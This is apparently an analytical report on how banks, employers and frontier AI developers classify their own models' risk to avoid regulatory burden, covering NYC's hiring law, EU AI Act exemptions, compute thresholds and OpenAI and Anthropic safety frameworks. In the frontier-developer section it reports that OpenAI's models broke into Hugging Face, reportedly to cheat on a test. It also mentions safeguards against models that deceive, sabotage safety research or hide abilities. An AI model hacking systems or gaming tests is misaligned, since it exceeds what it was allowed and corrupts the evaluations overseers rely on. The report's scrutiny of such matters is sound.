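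The bank could instead re-rate models close to a cut-off, which is better than random sampling for finding errors but worse for estimating how many there are. If 15 of the 30 wrong tiers are among the 100 models nearest the cut-off, re-rating 60 of those 100 would find nine errors on average, against three for a random sample of 60. But nine errors in 60 is a rate of 15%, and applying that rate to all 600 models would give an estimate of 90 wrong tiers instead of 30.

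Re-rating 60 models costs $1.2 million at the $20,000 per check assumed earlier, and correcting three tiers saves the same amount. The bank can also estimate how many errors remain among the other 540 models. But the sample is a weak deterrent, because each low-tier model has a 10% chance of selection and the owner in the earlier example would understate a model's tier unless the chance of detection reached two thirds.

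### Internal audit

Internal audit can test whether the second line does this work. The PRA expects internal audit to verify independently that both model owners and the risk function follow the bank's policies, and to report its findings to the board. The Federal Reserve describes a similar role but allows for banks whose audit function isn't involved in model risk management. The Federal Reserve doesn't generally expect auditors to repeat validations.

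To check tiering, auditors could start with the record of disputes. If owners win 30 out of 40, the second line may be conceding too easily, or owners may appeal only when the tool has made an obvious mistake. Auditors can tell the difference by checking whether the evidence supports the reasons given in a sample of cases. They should also read some files in which a reviewer accepted a low tier without asking any questions, because tiers that nobody challenges don't appear in the dispute record.

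In its 2013 bulletin, FHFA asks the model risk group and internal audit at large companies to harmonise their rankings of models. Consistent rankings are convenient and prevent an owner from choosing the one that suits them. But if the auditors simply adopt the model risk group's ranking, that group's mistakes will affect which models they audit. They would do better to rate some models themselves first and examine the differences before agreeing on a common list.

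Kiritz and colleagues noticed that supervisors increasingly seemed to expect auditors to assess whether the tiering process was reasonable. They also describe some firms that treat the tiering tool as a model, with its own documentation and validation. Validating the tool is a good way to find a badly chosen weight, but it won't reveal that a model owner has deliberately entered false information, even if the tool is well designed.

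### What examiners can do after April 2026

An examiner can ask for the same ledgers and logs as the second line, and doesn't have to keep working with the model's owner afterwards. SR 26-2 changed what US examiners can do after finding a wrong tier. In it, the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though in the first footnote they kept the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

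If a bank with $40 billion of loans puts the model for its $12 billion of mortgages in the lowest tier and never validates it, an examiner could plausibly argue that leaving 30% of the bank's loans dependent on an unvalidated model is unsafe. If the model covers only $200 million, that argument is hard to make, even if the model's owner plainly gave a false answer. The footnote therefore protects best against the largest errors. An examiner who finds one small model in the wrong tier may have to show that there are many more, which is another use for a random sample.

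#### More attention to classification

MathWorks' *Under SR 26-2, Misclassification Is the New Model Risk* predicts that examiners will now concentrate on how banks classify models, because materiality decides how much oversight a model gets and classification has therefore become the most important judgement. A bank must be able to answer any suspicion that it lowered tiers just to save work. MathWorks says rating a model too low is worse than rating it too high, because if the model fails, the bank's own records will show that it chose to give an important model fewer resources. It advises banks to lean towards the higher tier in borderline cases, and not to let a trading desk classify its own models alone.

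This is good advice for a bank that wants to manage its risk well. But MathWorks is a software company predicting what examiners will do, and it doesn't cite any examination in which this has happened.

#### A weaker threat

The regulators' wording suggests instead that banks now have less to fear from giving a model the wrong tier. Before April 2026, a bank that skipped a validation could expect an examiner to cite the guidance. Now the examiner has to show that the bank broke a law or engaged in an unsafe practice, and a low tier on a model that hasn't failed is weak evidence of either.

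The legal change may be smaller than it looks. MathWorks relays a Risk.net report in which a former senior US bank regulator argued that the rewrite was aimed mainly at examiners, some of whom had been treating the old guidance as a set of hard requirements. He noted that regulators said in 2018 that guidance doesn't have the force of law. Rules adopted in 2021 confirmed that departing from it can't by itself lead to an enforcement action or a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a weakness. But if some examiners kept enforcing the guidance as binding, banks had reason to fear enforcement despite those rules. A rewrite that changes examiners' behaviour can therefore weaken that threat even if it changes little in law.

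#### How both could be true

Examiners could scrutinize classification more closely and still have less power to punish the misclassification they find. In the earlier example, an owner faced a $200,000 validation and a $100,000 penalty, so understating paid if the chance of detection was below two thirds. Suppose closer scrutiny raises that chance from 50% to 70%. Understating no longer pays if the penalty stays at $100,000. But if the bank cuts the owner's penalty to $50,000 because it has less to fear from supervisors, the threshold rises to 80% and understating still pays.

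A bank can keep its penalty for owners who give false answers, because a false answer breaks the bank's own policy whatever supervisors think of the guidance. The effect of SR 26-2 on owners therefore depends heavily on whether banks enforced their tiers because they valued the tiers themselves or because examiners did.

Examination findings since April 2026 would best show which effect is stronger, but they are usually confidential. For now, the weaker-threat reading has more support because it rests on the regulators' text, while the other rests on a forecast of how examiners will behave. A bank that relies on the weaker-threat reading is still taking a risk. MathWorks reports that risk managers at large banks see the guidance as a product of the current administration's approach, which a later one could reverse. An examiner in 2030 might then ask why the bank moved a model to a low tier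 in 2026, and the owner who supplied the answers may have left.

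## Evidence from AI laws that rely on self-classification

Some AI laws let a company decide whether its own system is in the regulated class. The bank evidence suggests that companies will use that freedom to avoid regulation. Their incentive may be stronger than it is in model tiering, because the whole company saves the cost of complying while job applicants or the public bear much of the risk. This is closer to the position of the German banks that estimated their own default probabilities.

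### What the bank evidence predicts

| In banks | Expected counterpart under an AI law |
|---|---|
| Calling a model a calculator | Reading the legal definition narrowly, so that the tool is out of scope |
| Leaving out a downstream use | Describing a system that shapes decisions as a mere aid to staff |
| Splitting a model or a change | Selling one system as several, or spreading its training or redesign over several steps |
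| Scores just below a cut-off | AI models just below a computing threshold, or developers just below a revenue threshold |

All four should be more common where nobody checks claims of low risk. But banks near the $10 billion asset threshold seem to have limited their growth instead of misreporting it, so some AI companies may also change what they do, not just how they describe it. Others may claim a higher risk class than the law requires because they fear blame.

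### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers automated employment decision tools, software that uses machine learning or similar methods to help screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

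The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The city doesn't require a minimum ratio, but under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory.

The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. The first weights the score at 40% and two interviews at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score at 30% and the interviews at 35% each, so it doesn't. An outsider can't see these weights, and the second employer's recruiters may in practice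 reject everyone with a low score.

#### What 391 employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), the main study of the law, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
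| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both documents. The overall audit rate of 5% may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers had found 14 employers with posted audits in a pilot study and added them to the list from which they drew the sample. But the students could also miss documents. Emails to the employers turned up two more audits, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, because most of the employers on the list had hired Cornell University graduates.

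Few employers seem to have published audits after the law's first month. The pilot study found 19 audits within a month of the law taking effect, five of them from software vendors. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports another group's count for the first six months, which was also 19.

#### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

An employer without a posted audit may be evading the law, either by skipping an audit it knows its tool needs or by paying for one and keeping the result private. But it may also have lawfully judged that its tool has too little influence on decisions for the law to apply. It may not use such a tool, or it may never have heard of the law. *Null Compliance* also lists more mundane reasons, such as an employer still looking for an auditor or posting the report where nobody can find it.

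The study's title refers to this problem. Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because they don't know how many employers have a tool that needs an audit. The next table uses invented shares to show how much this matters for the 267 employers with jobs in the city, assuming all 14 posted audits were for tools the law covers.

| Share of employers with a covered tool | Employers that need an audit | Share of these that posted one |
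|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 88% |
| 20% | 53 | 26% |
| 60% | 160 | 9% |

The 14 audits could therefore reflect nearly full compliance or widespread evasion. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. Those employers could have read the law's scope narrowly, or their tools could really play a minor part. Some employers told applicants that they didn't rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough to put a tool out of scope.

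One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, which is a real change in behaviour. Employers also have some discretion in deciding whether a job's location means it needs a bias audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) told auditors that a fully remote job needs an audit if the employer's only office is in the city, and doesn't if the employer has no office there. An employer with offices both inside and outside the city has to analyse the facts of its own case.

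Some employers apparently did more than the law required. Four posted audits although they had no open jobs in the city, and one published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. This resembles over-tiering by a cautious bank, and it makes the number of posted audits an even less reliable measure of how many employers comply.

#### Favourable results and hidden audits

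The content of the posted audits is better evidence of evasion than their number. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they reported were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This is direct testimony that some employers withheld results the law required them to publish, though the auditors didn't say how many.

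*Null Compliance* describes one possible example. Before the students began their search, an employer had removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas. The employer didn't answer the researchers, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

An employer with a bad audit has a strong reason to hide it, because publishing it could help someone sue for discrimination. Avoiding a lawsuit may save the employer far more than the audit costs. Employers with the most harmful tools therefore have the most to gain from staying out of scope, so the posted audits are probably a poor guide to unaudited tools.

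#### Weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department responsible.

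The department had also reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The 17 are unproven, and several could come from one company. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Under the payoff condition, this would do little to deter an employer. The fine can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Suppose an audit and the legal risk of publishing it would cost the employer $50,000. Ignoring the law is then cheaper on average if the chance of detection is below 50,000/597,500, or about 8%, even if the city always imposes the maximum fine. If the department catches about 6% of problems in posted audits, it may well catch a smaller share of the employers that post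 nothing. *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, reported no known complaints to the department.

The department and the Comptroller reviewed only employers that had posted audits, so neither tested whether other employers were right to consider themselves exempt. Similarly, the inspector general who counted examinations of Fannie Mae's high-risk models did not test whether other models belonged in that tier. To find a wrong claim of exemption, someone has to visit employers without an audit and watch their recruiters use the tool. The department has agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations "where appropriate". But *Null Compliance* reports that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, so it may struggle to take these steps without a complaint.

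The city government also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to a separate state audit covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The increase could equally be due to better reporting or to agencies using more AI.

### The EU exemption for listed systems

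Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including recruitment. A system built for one of these uses normally counts as high-risk, so its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must manage its risks, test it, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. But the provider can decide that a listed system isn't high-risk.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of this exemption. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must meet at least one of four conditions:

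- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a tool that predicts each applicant's performance from personal data could not qualify for the exemption, though one that converts CVs into a standard format could.

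The conditions depend on what the system is "intended" to do, and the provider describes that intention. A company could market a tool as preparing files for recruiters even if it expects most recruiters to interview only the candidates at the top of the list. The 2026 amendments use a different test for AI safety components in machines and other products. A system used only for convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An authority can check whether failure would be dangerous without accepting the provider's description. The exemption for listed systems also has a test of actual harm, but the term "significant risk" leaves more room for argument.

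#### What the provider must record

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before putting the system on the market, and show it to national authorities on request. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database, under the rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration*. The European Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but the final amendments kept it. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describe registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, though the regulation removes two items from the registration form.

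An authority could use this register to draw a random sample of exempt systems and check each provider's reasoning, much as a bank can re-rate a sample of its low-tier models. But providers only have to register systems with a use on the list, so the sample would miss systems whose providers read the list narrowly and decided it didn't cover their use. New York City has no similar register for hiring tools.

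#### What a wrong judgement costs

Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption must evaluate the system. If the authority finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and may set a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

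*Article 99* sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million. The amendments reduce the maximum for "small mid-caps" (companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized) to the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €100 million could pay at most €3 million.

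The fines are large, but a provider that made an honest mistake pays none if it complies on time, so the penalty in the payoff condition is zero. The threat of a large fine therefore depends on proof of intent. The best evidence of intent may be the provider's own written assessment, which the provider has a strong incentive to make sound sincere.

Authorities "may" check exempt systems using the database, but Article 80 sets no minimum number of checks. An authority with a small staff could wait for complaints, as New York City did.

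#### Splitting and old systems

A provider could split a recruitment system into one tool that extracts facts from CVs, another that scores them and a third that sorts the scores, then claim the exemption for the first and third. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, may limit this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers interconnected systems, including AI agents, that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Under that reading, an authority could assess the three tools together. The draft was still open to revision when Arthur Cox described it.

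The law's timing also gives providers an incentive to launch early. The high-risk rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, and a system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A provider could launch before the deadline and then make many small changes, each of which it considers insignificant. EU banks face an explicit ban on splitting changes to their capital models this way, but the AI Act's clause on older systems has no rule for adding changes together.

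The EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so there are no enforcement cases or registered exemptions to show how providers behave. The EU exemption can't yet confirm the predictions drawn from banks, though the register should eventually supply better data than New York's law has.

### Thresholds for computing power and revenue

Other AI laws use numerical thresholds, which seem to leave less room for interpretation. The most common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and compute is easier to measure than the dangerous capabilities that developers' own safety policies try to assess. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes the objections that compute may be a poor proxy for risk and that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

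The EU presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations may still have these duties.

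In the US, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It combines affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot get below the revenue threshold by splitting up. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers with revenue of at least $500 million, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). The leading developers earn far more than that, so bunching below the revenue threshold is more likely among smaller developers.

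#### What counts as training

A developer can train a model in several stages, build it from another model, or modify it after release, so the total compute depends on which of these steps the law counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines the gaps in the EU law and in a US executive order that is no longer in force. The figures in the following table are invented and are in units of 10^24 operations, so the EU threshold of 10^25 operations appears as 10.

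| Method | Example | Added together | Largest part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on selected data) | 8 for the first stage, 3 for fine-tuning | 11 | 8 |
| Distillation (training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs) | 9 for the teacher, 6 for the student | 15 | 9 |
| Expansion (enlarging a trained model and training it further) | 6 for the original, 5 for the expansion | 11 | 6 |

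All three models pass the threshold if the law adds everything, and none does if it counts the parts separately. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which suggests adding up the compute from all stages of a single model's training. The US order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. SB 53 counts a developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

Models built from other models are harder to classify. In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos found that the AI Act didn't make clear whether the compute used to train a teacher model counts toward its student's total if the teacher itself is below the threshold. They estimate that reusing a model this way can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. In the best case, a student trained with 6 × 10^24 operations could match a model that would need 6 × 10^25 from scratch, six times the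 EU threshold. They recommend that regulators account for this reduction when counting compute. They also suggest counting fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because fine-tuning begins to improve performance by a statistically significant amount at around that point.

A threshold for modifications can give developers a reason to split a large modification into smaller ones. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Three rounds of 2 × 10^25 operations would each fall below the first limit, though together they would total twice that limit. A regulator would have to decide whether the three rounds were one modification, just as a bank supervisor has to decide whether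 three recalibrations are one change.

A developer can also use more compute after training, by letting the model work longer on each answer. This compute doesn't count towards the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of compute per answer usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. But the developer then pays for the extra compute every time someone uses the model, which could easily cost a popular service more than complying with the law.

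These savings matter most for models that would otherwise be moderately above the threshold. A developer planning to use 10^27 operations would find it much harder to stay below 10^25 without making a weaker model.

#### Looking for bunching

No published study appears to have tested whether AI models bunch just below a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds* cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that such a threshold encourages developers to optimise models to fall below it without making them less dangerous. This is a prediction, and nobody has shown that a developer has done it.

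*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collects outside estimates for several models, including four near the EU threshold:

| Model | Estimated training operations | Multiple of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 |

Two of the four models are below the threshold, but neither is close to it. All four came out before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Four models are also far too few to show a pattern.

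Developers have ordinary reasons to use less compute. Training is expensive, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* points out that research incentives push scientists to find cheaper methods. Distilled models also cost less to run, so a company may make one for customers without considering the law.

More efficient training and deliberate avoidance of the threshold should leave different patterns. If a new method cuts compute by 30%, a model that would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 operations takes 0.91 × 10^25 and drops below the 10^25 threshold. But a model that would have taken 0.9 × 10^25 also drops, to 0.63 × 10^25. The whole distribution shifts down, and there is no particular reason for models to cluster at the threshold. Avoidance should produce a cluster just below 10^25 and a gap just above it, and leave models that need several times more compute largely unaffected.

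The Commission can change the threshold, which would allow the same test as moving the cut-off on a bank's scorecard. Bunching would still be hard to detect with the available data. Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and some developers don't disclose how they trained theirs. If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model listed at 8 × 10^24 could have used anything from 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25, so researchers couldn't tell which side of the threshold it was on.

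## How frontier AI developers rate their own models

A developer can count the operations it uses to train a model, but it is much harder to measure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. For most such dangers, no law sets a threshold, and the leading developers set their own in published safety frameworks.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, each company describes a dangerous level of capability, tests each new model, decides whether the model has reached that level, and applies the safeguards it has set for that level. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. According to Fortune (2026), it promises not to release a model rated High in an area such as cybersecurity until safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, with the right tools,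 can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. "Many" and "well-protected" are about as open to argument as "complex" is in the US definition of a bank model.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research is more quantitative. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a pace of improvement, observed or expected, that fits two years of normal progress into one. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

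Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year on some index before AI helped with the research, and now gain 19. The ratio is 1.9, just short of the threshold. If the earlier rate was 9 points, the ratio is 2.1, which is above the threshold. The rating depends on a baseline that nobody can observe any more, because AI now helps with most of the work.

### How the process compares with a bank's

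| | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence | The model's owner, whose answers others can check against ledgers and logs | The developer, which designs and runs most of the tests |
| Who can overrule the rating | The head of model risk management or a committee | An internal safety group or a board committee |
| What a higher rating costs | Validation and delay | Safeguards, extra computing and a later release |
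| Whether an outsider can reopen it | An examiner can, though with less power since April 2026 | An evaluator can publish another view if the company grants access |

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it may review its determinations with a Safety Advisory Group, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Like a bank's second line, these reviewers don't have to ship the product but belong to an organisation that wants it shipped. The whole company gains from a low rating, so its senior managers have less reason than a bank's to correct one that is too low.

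A developer can gain a lot by understating a model's risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing. If that applied to $1 billion of computing, it would cost $200 million, a thousand times the cost of validation in the earlier bank example. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps fines at $1 million per violation. Under the payoff condition, these two figures mean that understating pays unless the chance of detection is above 99.5%. The fine alone is therefore almost no deterrent, so a developer that rates its own model as high-risk must have some other reason.

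Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it rates the danger that remains after safeguards. Most banks avoid rating this residual risk, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the drawback of rating it. Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Until then, the lower rating had apparently relied on the faulty filters. This looks like an honest error, and Anthropic disclosed it, but a rating of inherent risk wouldn't have needed correcting.

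### High ratings as a precaution

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated it as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

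OpenAI voluntarily chose the higher classification in both cases of doubt, whereas an owner trying to avoid validation would have chosen the lower one. EU law requires a bank to choose the higher category when it is unsure how to classify a change to its capital model.

It is less clear how much this burdened OpenAI, since it released both models despite the ratings. GPT-6 Astra is a better test, because the prospect of a Critical rating held up work on the model. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger controls, and told Fortune (2026) that tighter security had taken "substantial engineering work". On 1 September, after further tests, it rated Astra Critical, making it the first OpenAI model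 with that rating.

That decision counts against a simple prediction that developers will under-rate their models, but the circumstances were unusual. In July, OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on a test. After that, OpenAI would have had difficulty defending a modest rating for cyber capability.

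In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Outsiders will find the CB-2 judgement much harder to check, because testers can compare a model's advice on a known weapon with what specialists already know, but have no such reference for a novel one.

### Three disputed releases

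In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model, and the company later added that it didn't surpass o3, another OpenAI model, in intelligence. If so, a separate assessment might have found nothing new. But a model owner at a bank makes the same argument when they call a model a calculator to avoid validation. Here the developer decides that the release falls outside the process and doesn't publish the document that would let others check that decision.

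Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. It replied to critics that the release had been experimental and that it had tested the model internally. A trial can be a sensible way to find faults, but the public was already using the model, and "experimental" described Google's intentions better than the number of users. Banks have the same difficulty with pilots. Still, the delay was short, and a late model card isn't evidence that Google rated the model wrongly.

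The 2026 dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex was over safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accepted the model's High rating for cybersecurity. But Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and that those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the system card.

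OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it published the clarification together with the first model that benefited from it. A bank could do something similar by putting a model in tier 1 and then deciding that tier 1 doesn't always require a full validation. A developer can give a model a high rating and then read the resulting duties narrowly, so counting high ratings isn't enough to show that the developer is cautious.

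### Anthropic's research threshold

The best-documented low rating concerns AI research at Anthropic, because METR re-examined it twice in one year. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and doesn't take money from their developers. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research as "very low". METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Some of it came from a small survey of how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the rating on this evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the report. METR still thought the argument didn't adequately support the rating in the updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section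 in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The rating was probably right, but the case for it was weak. The miscounted answer helped Anthropic, but a single clerical error is not evidence of intent.

The August report was closer to the threshold. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

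A ratio of 1.97 against a cut-off of 2 looks a lot like a bank model that scores 79 when tier 1 starts at 80, though there are reasons not to read too much into the similarity. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". SiliconANGLE also noted that the public report expressed less confidence than before. But the public didn't get the number, and "less than 2" leaves a very different impression from "1.97, and possibly more".

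METR's wider investigation, published on 5 November, estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An honest rater could use that interval to defend a rating on either side of the threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

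Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its position changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It might "imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration in the past |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain |
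| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected |

The last entry is based on Zinner's newsletter, which credits a bot as co-author but quotes the share prospectus directly. Zinner points out that the last two entries are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic could have used that distinction as a reason to wait, but it declared the threshold met.

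### Changing the rules near a threshold

Instead of understating a model's risk, a developer can change what the rating requires. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi relays this complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Anthropic defended the rewrite by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

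That argument is serious, and no public evidence shows that a particular model prompted the change. But the rewrite affects how much the November determination proves, because a company has less to lose by giving an honest high rating if reaching a threshold no longer obliges it to stop. When Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, it said it was "evaluating the implications". Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record AI development work more closely and do more security research once the threshold is met. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic won't commit to following them alone.

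OpenAI's record is mixed. In April 2025 it gave itself the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, when Astra was close to Critical, it announced another rewrite of the framework, along with more monitoring and tighter security. By November it also required stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training and had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

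Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a developer to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the company to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed the threshold, even if it hasn't. A bank that recalibrates a crowded scorecard is doing the first of these, often for good reasons. But the developer also decides whether a model "seems harmless", and the threshold was supposed to replace that judgement with a standard fixed in advance.

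Outsiders can at least watch for such changes if companies keep the old versions. Zinner found the shift in Anthropic's position by comparing three drafts of one paragraph. Anthropic also publicly archives its former safety goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One goal was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic marked it complete in October 2026, almost three months early, based on its own comparison.

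### Publicity, liability and the predictions

The prediction that developers would read definitions narrowly has some support. OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and that one set of safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. Fear of blame also seems to push ratings up, as it can in banks. Astra and the research threshold are both counterexamples to the crudest prediction, that a developer will avoid a burdensome rating whenever nobody can force it to accept one.

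Splitting and bunching can't be tested because developers don't publish scores on a common scale, and each has only a few models near any threshold. The known disputes also concern famous models, so counting them would miss any obscure or unreleased model that a developer has wrongly placed below a threshold.

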